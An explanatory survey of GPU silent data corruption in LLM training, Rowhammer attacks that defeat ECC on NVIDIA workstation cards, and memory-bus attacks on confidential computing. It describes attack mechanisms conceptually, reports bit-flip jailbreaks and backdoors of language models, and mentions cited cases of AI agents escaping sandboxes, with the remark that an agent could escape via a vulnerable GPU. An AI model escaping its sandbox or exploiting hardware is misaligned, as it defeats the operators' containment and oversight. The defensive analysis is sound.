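*LLM-PRISM* followed simulated defects through complete training runs. Its researchers, several of them at NVIDIA, simulated faults in the H100's circuits and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then replayed these patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training two small versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights. In 7,664 runs they saw four kinds of damage:

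- **Spike and recover.** The loss jumps, the software skips the bad step, and training returns to normal.
- **Spike and degrade.** The jumps come so often that training cannot recover.
- **Silent degradation.** The loss settles at a worse level without any jump or NaN.
- **Gradual drift.** The loss looks normal while the weights move further and further from where they should be.

Depending on the model and the number format, 57–76% of runs still ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

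| Number format | Normal result | Changed result | No usable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, float16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| 8-bit | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

*LLM-PRISM* ranks the 8-bit format as the most resilient because the runs that did not crash were almost unharmed. "Resilient" is an odd description, since 42% of runs in this format crashed. An operator might still prefer it, because a crash is much easier to notice than a slightly worse model.

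Faults in up to 1% of training steps did not measurably harm perplexity, but faults in 5% or more did. With a float16 fault at every step, the typical run still ended close to the normal perplexity of 28.5, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or more. Some of the larger models were less accurate on two tests of language understanding even though their perplexity was nearly normal.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao used a simpler fault, flipping a chosen bit in the inputs to matrix multiplications. They trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, built like Meta's LLaMA, on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. In the forward pass, flipping the exponent's most significant bit often produced NaNs, while flipping its other bits caused at most brief spikes in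 the loss. In the backward pass, exponent flips could raise the overall size of the gradients from about 2 to as much as 10^19.

Training software partly protects against this with gradient clipping. If the gradients' overall size G exceeds a limit τ, the software multiplies all of them by τ/G. This contains most spikes, but when G is infinite the factor is zero, so the software throws away every gradient from that step. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that this could let a single faulty GPU in a large job waste the work thousands of healthy ones did in that step.

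In their main experiment, a fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted for one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50 for the smallest model, 3.37 instead of 3.25 for the middle one and 3.34 instead of 3.26 for the largest. Models trained without faults had reached the same loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. The team had chosen the most damaging places for the faults.

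*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of faults in different parts of a language model. In the model's attention mechanism, each token has a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first takes in. In two models of about 130 million weights, faults in the values made the loss jump, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Faults in the queries and keys hardly moved the loss at first, yet left the largest difference at the end of the runs. The likely reason is that attention converts the match scores into shares that add up to 1, so wrong shares still look normal while the model learns from the wrong tokens. The runs lasted only about 800 to 950 steps, with new faults throughout, so it is unclear whether the models would have recovered with longer training.

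| Where or how often the fault strikes | At first | By the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction bits in a matrix multiplication (Altenbernd and colleagues) | No visible effect | No measurable effect on the loss |
| Attention values, forward pass (Xia and colleagues) | Large jump in loss | Mostly fades |
| Attention queries and keys, forward pass (Xia and colleagues) | Little change in loss | Largest lasting difference |
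| Exponent bits, backward pass (Altenbernd and colleagues) | Huge gradients, then a bump in the loss | Lost progress |
| Weight gradients on one of 16 GPUs (*LLM-PRISM*) | Little | Little |
| Any place, in 5% of steps or more (*LLM-PRISM*) | Repeated jumps, or no sign at all | Often normal, sometimes a crash or a much worse model |

Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust, but in *LLM-PRISM* faults in its outputs were among the most harmful, and about 60% of the affected runs crashed at the higher fault rates. The size of the faults probably explains the difference, since *LLM-PRISM* corrupted whole patches of numbers and Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits. The findings on gradients are easier to reconcile, because averaging across 16 GPUs dilutes one GPU's bad weight gradients, and training on a single GPU has no such averaging.

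### Training on chips that are really faulty

A few teams have used genuinely defective hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Ma, Pei and colleagues, was the first study to compare training on healthy servers with training on servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, Ma and Pei's team found that the errors could lead to different final weights, and that they caused loss spikes of varying severity when the team fine-tuned existing models.

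Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, trained the same model on each of 12 faulty servers. With ordinary settings, the worst server's final loss was only 0.17% higher than a healthy server's. With a learning rate ten times as high, which makes each update larger and training less stable, five servers gave clearly worse results, and training on one of them broke down. When training at the high rate started from a model that had completed its first 2,000 steps on a healthy server, the worst loss was only 0.05% higher. *LLM-PRISM* also found that early faults did more harm than late ones.

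Silent hardware errors are hard to recognise. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job with a suspicious spike in its loss. Engineers restarted the job repeatedly from the same checkpoint, and the spike appeared in the first two runs, vanished in the next two, and returned at different steps in the fifth and sixth. A software bug would normally have appeared at the same step each time. In another case, a GPU miscounted how many tokens to send to one part of a model, and the program crashed several lines later with a message about mismatched sizes, although the code at that line was correct. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a bug in such cases before they suspect the hardware.

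### Wrong answers in serving

Most of the evidence on errors while models are answering users comes from injected faults. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues found that random bit flips reduced the quality of language models' answers more than researchers had assumed, and that larger models were no more resilient than smaller ones. *LLM-PRISM* reports that the study included more than 13 million runs. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected faults into individual GPU instructions while models were answering, measured which types of instruction were most likely to cause a silent error or a crash, and used those measurements to estimate how vulnerable whole models are.

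Serving lacks several of training's protections. It has no averaging over thousands of GPUs and no later steps that might repair the damage. Operators also have no loss curve to watch, because nobody knows the right answer to a user's question in advance. But a miscalculation in serving affects only one conversation and does not change the weights. If 2,000 servers each run their own copy of a model, a single faulty GPU can spoil at most one answer in 2,000. That would be a minor nuisance for a chatbot, but a faulty GPU in a hospital's only server could affect every scan.

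*Trustworthy AI in the Cloud* (Bosio, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) considers both training and serving and proposes dedicated hardware monitors to detect silent errors. Production counts like ByteDance's are hard to find for serving, so it is not known how many wrong answers users receive because of faulty chips.

### Finding the faulty chip

Tests miss many of the GPUs that produce silent errors. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics, which take hours, on eight machines known to have produced silent errors, and the tests caught two. This was a hard sample, since all eight had passed strict tests before entering the cluster. In an earlier ByteDance system, the diagnostics reportedly found about 70% of faulty GPUs, but Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60%. Many defects cause errors only when a particular calculation uses particular numbers,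 and some do so very rarely even then. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and one run went wrong.

It is more effective to check the real work as it happens. Large models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and there is a cheap way to check a product without repeating it. Suppose a GPU has to multiply

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The correct product is AB = [19 22; 43 50]. The check works as follows:

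1. Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
2. Multiply A by these two sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. Add up each row of the product: 19 + 22 = 41, and 43 + 50 = 93. The numbers match.

Suppose a faulty circuit turns the 43 into 47. The second row then adds up to 97 instead of 93, so that row contains an error of 4. The first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, so the wrong number is where that row and column meet, and subtracting 4 corrects it. The row check relies on the identity (AB)**1** = A(B**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ multiplications, and the row check adds only 4,096², or one for every 4,096. The row check can't detect errors that cancel out within a row, or a value in A or B that was already wrong before the multiplication.

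Rounding causes more trouble. In bfloat16, numbers between 256 and 512 are stored in steps of 2, so an entry in the product can be off by 1 on a healthy GPU. Over a row of thousands of entries, these differences can hide a real error. Lei and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up the rows inside the chip, where GPUs hold results in a more precise 32-bit format before rounding them. Without this, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the check to catch it as reliably. If the check finds a mismatch, their system repeats the suspicious part of the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the results differ.

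The same system checks calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. The two results should match bit for bit, so the system compares a short fingerprint of each. This check found 12 of ByteDance's 18 incidents, partly because it covers more kinds of calculation. Serving has no backward pass, so a serving system would have to repeat calculations just for this check.

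Altenbernd and colleagues look for suspicious jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeat the training step when they see one. In their experiments, this brought the loss back to normal. However, they switched the fault off while repeating the step, and Xia and colleagues did the same when testing their own system. A GPU that makes the same mistake every time would make it again in the repeated step, and the operator would conclude that the step had been fine.

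Xia and colleagues also make errors in the backward pass less harmful by scaling up the gradients. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping a 0 to a 1 makes the number much larger. For example, a gradient of 2^(−20) has the exponent 01101011 in bfloat16, and flipping the fourth bit makes it 65,536 times larger. If the software first multiplies the gradients by 2^15, this exponent becomes 01111010, and the same flip makes the number 65,536 times smaller, which does little damage. The software divides the gradients by 2^15 before it updates the weights. The first exponent bit is still 0 after scaling, so a flip there is as bad as before.

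Zheng and colleagues replay training steps when something looks wrong. Their system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares the results. It found 40 faulty GPUs at ByteDance and let training resume within about an hour. The method requires training to be exactly repeatable, but GPUs normally add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding slightly each time. Fixing the order changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

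| Defence | Cost | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's diagnostics | Hours per GPU, out of service | Caught 2 of 8 faulty machines (Lei and colleagues) |
| Watching the loss | Almost nothing | Caught 16% of injected faults (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Repeating steps with suspicious updates | About 1% (Altenbernd and colleagues); 11–12% (Xia and colleagues) | Restored the loss in the first test, only partly in the second |
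| Checksums and fingerprints | 0.86% when checking a sample, up to 2.6% for everything | Caught 8 of 8 faulty machines (Lei and colleagues) |
| Calculating queries and keys twice, with monitoring and scaling | 1.7% and 6.8% on two models | Almost normal results (Xia and colleagues) |
| Replay after an alarm | Under 4% | Caught 91% of injected faults (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Running everything twice | 100% more computing | Detects errors that the two copies do not share |

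Most of these figures come from the people who built each system, which can make a large difference. In the third row, Xia and colleagues measured over ten times the overhead that Altenbernd and colleagues had reported for the same idea, though on different models and hardware and with their own version of the method. The figures from ByteDance are the most convincing because they come from real jobs on about 10,000 GPUs. Even there, the checksums and fingerprints missed one faulty GPU because its error was in a part of the model they did not cover. Other checks found it.

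### From small models to large runs

The injection experiments are good evidence about how errors cause harm, but much weaker evidence about how much harm to expect. An infinite gradient cancels a training step in a model of any size, and a flipped exponent bit changes a number in the same way whether the model has 60 million weights or a trillion. However, Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests, and flips of a single exponent bit are more severe than most of the errors that Tung and colleagues observed. A large job also dilutes a bad gradient among thousands of GPUs instead of 16, unless the gradient is enormous. These differences suggest that the experiments exaggerate the danger.

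Tests on real faulty servers suggest the opposite. One of the 12 servers that Pei and colleagues used made no errors with their standard model. When they trained a much wider model on it, with 6,144 numbers per token instead of 2,304, the gradients grew until the calculation produced NaNs, and the run failed even when they skipped those steps. Another server made errors with 2,048 numbers per token but not with 1,024. Larger models may use more of the chip, including defective parts that smaller models don't use. Experiments that inject faults at a fixed rate cannot show this effect, because the researchers decide how often the chip fails.

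None of these studies trained a large model twice, with and without a known faulty GPU, and compared the results. Most plausibly, an occasional silent error does little lasting harm to a large training run, while a GPU that errs in several per cent of steps can spoil one, especially early on or when training is already unstable. Zheng and colleagues found faulty GPUs of both kinds. When they replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU, some gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million attempts.

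Checking for silent errors during training is fairly easy to justify. Checks that slow a 54-day run by 1% would add about half a day, much less than the weeks engineers could otherwise spend searching for a software bug that doesn't exist. When serving a model, whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

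## Does error-correcting memory stop deliberate bit flips?

Worn chips make errors wherever the defect is, and most of those errors do a model little harm. An attacker who can flip bits on purpose will look for the few whose flips would do serious harm. The best-known method, Rowhammer, flips bits in one row of memory by rapidly reading nearby rows. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine, only permission to run a program on it, which anyone can get by renting a GPU.

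NVIDIA has advised customers to switch on ECC to protect against deliberate bit flips. Some academic researchers doubted this would be enough, because attackers had already bypassed ECC in the memory of ordinary servers. In August 2026, a team at the University of Toronto published a way to bypass ECC on an NVIDIA GPU. It is unclear how many machines are at risk and how much ECC still helps.

### How reading one row disturbs the next

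DRAM cells sit in rows, and to read any cell, the chip activates its whole row, copying the contents into a buffer that thousands of rows share. Each activation makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. One activation is harmless, but after many thousands in quick succession, a weak cell can lose so much charge before its next refresh that its bit flips, even though no program has written to it.

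In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim review the problem, which they and others first described in 2014. They attribute the flips to electrical interference between cells, which gets worse as manufacturers make memory denser. They also note that the flips occur in predictable places. An attacker who finds a weak cell can therefore flip it again later.

The number of activations needed has fallen as memory has become denser. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite laboratory tests in which it dropped from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of main memory, to 10,000 in its successor DDR4 and 4,800 in a low-power type. On the GPU they studied, each row got a refresh every 22 milliseconds. A bank, which is a block of rows that share one buffer, can activate a row about every 45 nanoseconds, so the number of activations that fit between two refreshes is

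22 ms / 45 ns ≈ 490,000

Refreshing every row dozens of times as often would prevent most flips, but it would leave little time for useful reads.

Manufacturers instead added target row refresh (TRR). A circuit in the memory chip detects rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes the neighbouring rows an extra time. The circuit can track only a few rows, typically about 16 per bank, and a bank on these GPUs has at least 16,000. An attacker can therefore hide the activations that cause bit flips among activations of decoy rows. Researchers demonstrated this on DDR4 in 2020, and flips reappeared on roughly 30% of modern memory modules.

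### From ruined image models to control of the host

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, the RTX A6000. The card is a workstation model with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and some cloud providers also rent it out. After about 30 hours of hammering four memory banks, the team had found eight bit flips. GPUs had looked safer than CPUs because their memory responds more slowly and refreshes more often, and because NVIDIA does not publish how addresses correspond to rows.

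In the team's scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns on the same card, with ECC off. The attacker arranges for the victim's weights to occupy memory that contains a known weak cell, then flips the bit in that cell. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a float16 weight lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points in each of five image-recognition models. Wccftech's *Research Reveals GPUHammer’s Capability To Destroy AI Model Accuracy* gives the worst case as a fall from 80% to 0.1%.

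NVIDIA responded in July 2025 with a security notice citing the team's finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). This was correct for GPUHammer, because ECC repairs a single flip in a block of protected data, and GPUHammer caused so few flips that no two were likely to fall in the same block.

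However, many owners had ECC turned off. On an A6000, ECC takes up 3 gigabytes of memory and slows some programs by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out workstation GPUs with ECC disabled by default.

In 2026, three new attacks took over the machine rather than only damaging a model. They target page tables, which a GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. Page tables keep programs out of each other's data, and NVIDIA GPUs store them in the same memory that Rowhammer can disturb. If a bit flip makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to another page table, the attacker can edit that table and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

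The three attacks differ in how they get from the GPU to the host computer. GDDRHammer and GeForge redirect the GPU's reads and writes straight into the host's memory, which works only if the IOMMU is off. It is usually off by default in a computer's startup settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's driver has to exchange data with the GPU, so the IOMMU lets the GPU write to some of the driver's memory and does not check what it writes there. GPUBreach puts corrupted values in that memory. The driver, which runs on the host with full privileges, uses them without adequate checks and overwrites other parts of the host's memory.

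GPUBreach also copied a language model's weights and a cryptography program's secret keys. In another test, it changed one instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to 0%. That attack leaves every weight intact, so comparing the weights in memory with the originals would not reveal it.

The table compares the attacks using figures that Lin and colleagues collected for the GPUThor paper. All the flip counts are with ECC off.

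| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 | Ruined image models |
| GeForge (2026) | A6000 | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | A6000 | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000 | 72,768 | Control of the host |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 | Control of the host |
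| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with ECC on |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | Control of the host |

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues report a higher rate for their own attack, around 2,000 flips per gigabyte, but this is still far below GPUThor's. They tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable, so the earlier results did not come from one unusually weak card. They warned, based on attacks against CPU memory, that ECC would not stop Rowhammer, but their own attack needed ECC to be off.

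### Why a higher flip rate defeats the code

GPUThor produces so many more flips because it activates decoy rows less and the rows next to its target more. It activates each of those adjacent rows about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. This doesn't trigger TRR because TRR on these cards acts much less often than earlier teams had assumed.

From the card's behaviour, Lin and colleagues inferred that ECC on the A6000 protects data in blocks of 16 bytes, with one check byte for each. What matters to an attacker is how often two or three weak cells fall in the same block. If n flips land at random among N blocks, the expected numbers are roughly

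double flips ≈ n² / (2N)

triple flips ≈ n³ / (6N²)

A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. At GDDRHammer's 758 flips per gigabyte, the first formula gives 0.004 double flips per gigabyte, or 0.2 on a 48-gigabyte card, so an attacker who hammered the entire card would probably not find one. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, the formula gives 98 per gigabyte, or about 4,700 on the card. GPUThor's flip rate is 151 times GDDRHammer's, which makes double flips almost 23,000 times as common because their number grows with the square of the flip rate.

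The measured counts are close to these estimates. GPUThor reports 387 double flips and two triple flips from hammering four banks on each of four cards with ECC off. The A6000 had 53 of the double flips, and the formula predicts 49. The A5000 had 306, against a prediction of 266, and both triple flips, against the second formula's prediction of 0.5. The weak cells therefore seem to be spread almost at random, with slightly more clustering than chance would produce.

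Those tests show where ECC should fail. The team could test this with ECC switched on only on its own A6000, because it had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on. Hammering four banks for about a day each produced 94 double-flip errors and one triple flip. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* reported 11 double-flip errors in a day on a single bank, fewer than the average of 23.5 per bank in the paper's four-bank test.

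When the memory detects a double flip, the GPU shuts down, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, and until then the running program can still use the corrupted data. If the flips are in a page table, the attacker briefly has access to memory that should be out of reach. Of the 94 double-flip errors, 26 were in places suitable for this attack. With the IOMMU off, the team gained full control of the host in less than one millisecond and kept it after the GPU had crashed. With the IOMMU on, GPUBreach's longer route through the driver is hard to complete before the GPU shuts down.

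Three bit flips can look like one, in which case the memory "repairs" a fourth bit that was correct and counts this as a successful repair. Nothing crashes, so the attacker has as long as necessary. The team used the one triple flip it had found to take control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

The proof is sound, but it comes from one card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the team did not show this. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack than the A6000 because it has more than three times as many flips per gigabyte, but nobody has published a test of it with ECC enabled.

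ECC still makes the attack much slower. On an A6000 without ECC, GPUThor takes over the host in 1.1 minutes from start to finish, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method. With ECC on, the team first spent about four days searching for usable combinations of weak cells, and the takeover then took less than two minutes. The long search gives an operator a reasonable chance of noticing something, which is practically impossible when the whole attack takes about a minute.

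### Crashes that look like wear

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service does not need this precision. Hammering the A6000 with ECC on caused a double-flip error, and so a crash, about once an hour. Lin and colleagues assume that a cloud provider needs 0.3 hours to restore a server. With 23.5 crashes in 24 hours of running time, the mean time between failures is 1.02 hours, so availability is 1.02 / (1.02 + 0.3), or 77%. They estimate that an A5000 would crash every 20 minutes, which would reduce availability to about 53%.

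Automatic recovery could make this worse. Cluster management software treats repeated memory errors as a sign of a failing GPU, so it would take the server out of service and restart the interrupted job on another. If that job is the attack, it starts again on a healthy machine. Checkpoints and spare machines work well when failures are unrelated to the running program, but in this case the program causes them.

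An attacker can also exhaust row remapping, in which the GPU replaces damaged rows with spares. Each bank has eight spare rows. On the ninth error, the GPU reports that remapping has failed, which entitles the owner to a replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use this to get a free new card. Once a bank has run out of spares, its bad rows stay in use, so an attacker can return to the same weak cells after every reset.

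### What a few flips do to a language model

The image models that GPUHammer damaged are small by current standards, but research suggests that a few chosen flips can also compromise a language model with billions of weights. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2025), whose co-authors include the GPUHammer team, reports that at most 25 flips can jailbreak a language model, so that it answers requests its developers trained it to refuse. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so 25 is about one in five billion. For other neural networks, a 2025 paper on Rowhammer by Li and colleagues states in its title that a single flip is enough to insert a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

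This is consistent with the finding that most random errors fade. Most bits in a model have little influence on any particular answer, so a random flip usually has little effect. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate in advance which bits most influence the behaviour they want to change. Models with published weights are therefore the most exposed, though an attacker could also use GPUBreach to copy secret weights from the GPU's memory first.

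The attacker can flip only bits in weak cells. On an A6000, GPUHammer could flip about one bit in 540 million, and GPUThor can flip about one in 75,000. That gives the attacker far more bits to choose from, but ECC is still a good defence. Twenty-five chosen bits will almost always lie in 25 different blocks, and ECC repairs every one of them. To change those weights directly, the attacker would need to flip three bits in each of those blocks.

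Attackers can change a model's weights more easily by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which can let them write to all of the GPU's memory. They can then change as many weights as they like without any more flips, so a model that tolerates many flips is no safer than any other.

Users might not notice a subtle change. Rerunning a fixed set of old scans, as the hospital did after its security update, would reveal damage like GPUHammer's at once, but a jailbroken model or one with a backdoor can answer ordinary questions as well as before. Operators can remove altered weights by reloading the model from a clean file, but an attacker who still controls the host can alter them again.

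### Which memory has resisted so far

The biggest AI clusters use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not the cards that GPUThor broke. No published attack has flipped bits in a GPU's HBM. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one gigabyte of memory in each of several other cards and found no flips on the A30 (HBM2), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) or newer cards with GDDR6. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA also mentions HBM2e among the types that showed no flips. Wccftech's article on GPUHammer adds the A100, the H100 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card with GDDR7.

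These results are reassuring for now but do not prove that the memory is immune. The type of memory alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. The A10 showed no flips, although it has GDDR6 and belongs to the same generation as the vulnerable cards. The team suspects this is due to differences in how the chips implement TRR. Laboratory tests on HBM2 chips, which GPUHammer cites, did produce flips after about 20,000 activations. GDDR6 went from eight known flips to more than 100,000 per gigabyte in about a year, which is another reason for caution. NVIDIA itself warned that the risk depends on the memory device, platform, design and settings (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

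Some press coverage suggested that GPUThor also works on the A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, but the paper's claim is more limited. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs would cope better with deliberate crashes because they can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it. But their error-correcting code has the same strength, so a triple flip could still lead to a takeover, although nobody has shown a way to cause one on these GPUs.

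The newest types of GPU memory, HBM3 and GDDR7, also have error correction inside the memory chips. This should repair many single-bit flips before the data reaches the GPU. DDR5, the current main memory in servers, has similar protection, but researchers have still flipped bits in it.

An AI server with HBM also has ordinary memory for its host processors, which holds the operating system. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on servers with DDR4 and ECC. An owner who buys a data-centre GPU to avoid GPUThor therefore still has to consider attacks on the host memory.

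### What owners can do

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which pools computing capacity for researchers, summarised it for the sites that run its machines. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together instead of ECC alone. It also advises customers to monitor memory errors, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG warns that updating the driver does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

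The table shows which attacks have worked on an A6000 with each combination of settings.

| | IOMMU off | IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|
| ECC off | All four attacks that reach the host | GPUBreach; GPUThor |
| ECC on | GPUThor, with a double or triple flip | GPUThor, with a triple flip |

Switching on both leaves only the rarest attack route open, with a modest slowdown of up to 10%. That may annoy someone who edits videos, but it is reasonable for a company that lets strangers run programs on its GPUs. An owner whose card runs only trusted software has much less to gain, although ECC would still catch ordinary errors.

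Sharing cards between customers is a harder commercial problem. If customers take turns on one card, any of them can try to crash it or alter another's data. Giving each customer a separate card prevents this, but a card then sits idle whenever its customer has no work for it. The Next Web points out that many smaller cloud companies make their money by selling shared GPU time by the hour. For providers using the affected cards, separate cards are still the most reliable way to protect customers' data, because the protection does not depend on how many bits an attacker can flip.

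Giving each customer a separate card does not protect the host, because GPUBreach and GPUThor both work when the attacker is the only user. A customer who took over a rented server could also leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. The Next Web mentions that the attacking program could come from a package that a training script downloads automatically, or from an AI agent that its developers run in a sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain it), instead of from a human attacker. It cites two cases in July and August 2026 in which AI systems escaped such environments, though neither case involved a hardware flaw. An agent with direct access to a vulnerable GPU could also escape by exploiting the GPU.

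Monitoring takes little extra work, because operators already collect counts of corrected errors to find failing hardware. Hammering a card with ECC on should make the count jump, and operators would have time to react, since the team needed four days. The count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, but an alarm should have sounded long before then. Monitoring could still miss a triple flip, which looks like one ordinary correction, and a careful attacker can avoid the double flips that crash the GPU and trigger row remapping. The count also helps attackers, since an ordinary user can read it to learn when a weak cell has flipped. Operators could hide it from users, but Lin and colleagues found that a correction also delays the program slightly, which reveals the same information.

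Whoever receives the alarm also has to treat it as a possible attack. The safest response is to stop the running program and find out who owns it before moving any work to another machine.

Stronger codes would address the problem more directly. For a whole A5000, an estimate that assumes random flips gives about 25,000 double flips, 48 triple flips and 0.07 quadruple flips. On this estimate, a code that reliably detected three flips in a block would leave an attacker very few undetected errors to exploit, provided that the GPU also stopped before any program could use the bad data. The true numbers are probably higher because flips cluster. One existing option is Chipkill, a server memory code that can survive the failure of a whole memory chip. Stronger codes need more check bits and more memory traffic, and GPU buyers already complain about the overhead of the present code. A software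 update cannot add a stronger code to a finished card.

New memory designs could prevent the flips. With refresh management, the memory controller counts the activations in each bank and gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes when the count gets high. Per-row activation counting keeps a separate count for every row, so decoys no longer help the attacker. GPUHammer reported no known commercial use of either method in 2025. Some GDDR6X chips now appear to use refresh management, which may be why GPUThor failed on them. It is still unknown how much these designs would slow GPUs or how much memory they would use.

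Public reports of GPU Rowhammer attacks outside the laboratory are still hard to find. This is weak evidence that none have happened, because a victim might see only a card that keeps crashing and return it to the manufacturer. The GPUThor team planned to publish its code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where it presented the work. The code should let owners test their cards, but it also saves attackers months of work, and the affected cards will keep the same memory for as long as anyone uses them.

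## Do the chip's guarantees survive physical access?

A Rowhammer attacker only has to run a program, but someone who can open the server can also attach equipment to its memory or record its power use. This is a problem for confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's data secret even from the cloud operator, because the operator's technicians can open any of its servers.

Processor makers do not promise protection against those technicians. Intel (2025) told researchers that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". AMD and NVIDIA set similar limits, as does some of the research built on their chips. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of AI models, excludes attackers who tap the memory or swap the GPU. The usual justification is that the servers are in guarded buildings,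 and *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that such machines are harder to attack.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEE.fail* that many customers use trusted execution environments because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation, so the operator whom the system is meant to keep out has physical access to the machine.

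### Devices on the memory bus

The recent attacks all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer records the traffic between processor and memory, and an active one interferes with it. The attacker usually also needs control of the server's system software, which a dishonest operator already has.

The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, an eavesdropper sees only two encrypted values there. Once the eavesdropper learns which one means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key.

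Intel's earlier version for PCs did not have this weakness, but it protected at most 512 megabytes, whereas the server version covers up to a terabyte. One way to vary the encryption is to keep a counter for each block of memory. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, a terabyte of data would need another 128 gigabytes for counters, which the processor would also have to protect from tampering.

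| Attack | Memory | Device | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive | Attacked the keys behind attestation for SGX, an Intel technology that protects single programs |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active, under €50 | Read and changed SGX memory; made an altered AMD virtual machine pass attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive, under $1,000 | Stole an Intel attestation key; passed NVIDIA's attestation with no protection running |
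| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Active, $159 in parts | Copied a protected Intel virtual machine's memory; forged Intel attestation |

A team led by the Belgian university KU Leuven developed Battering RAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then later redirects protected addresses to memory locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). On 22 October 2025, the test equipment maker Keysight (2025) pointed out that neither of that autumn's first two attacks applied directly to DDR5 memory or Intel's TDX. TEE.fail, which works on both, became public six days later.

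Chuang and colleagues wanted to know whether a hobbyist could afford such an attack. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

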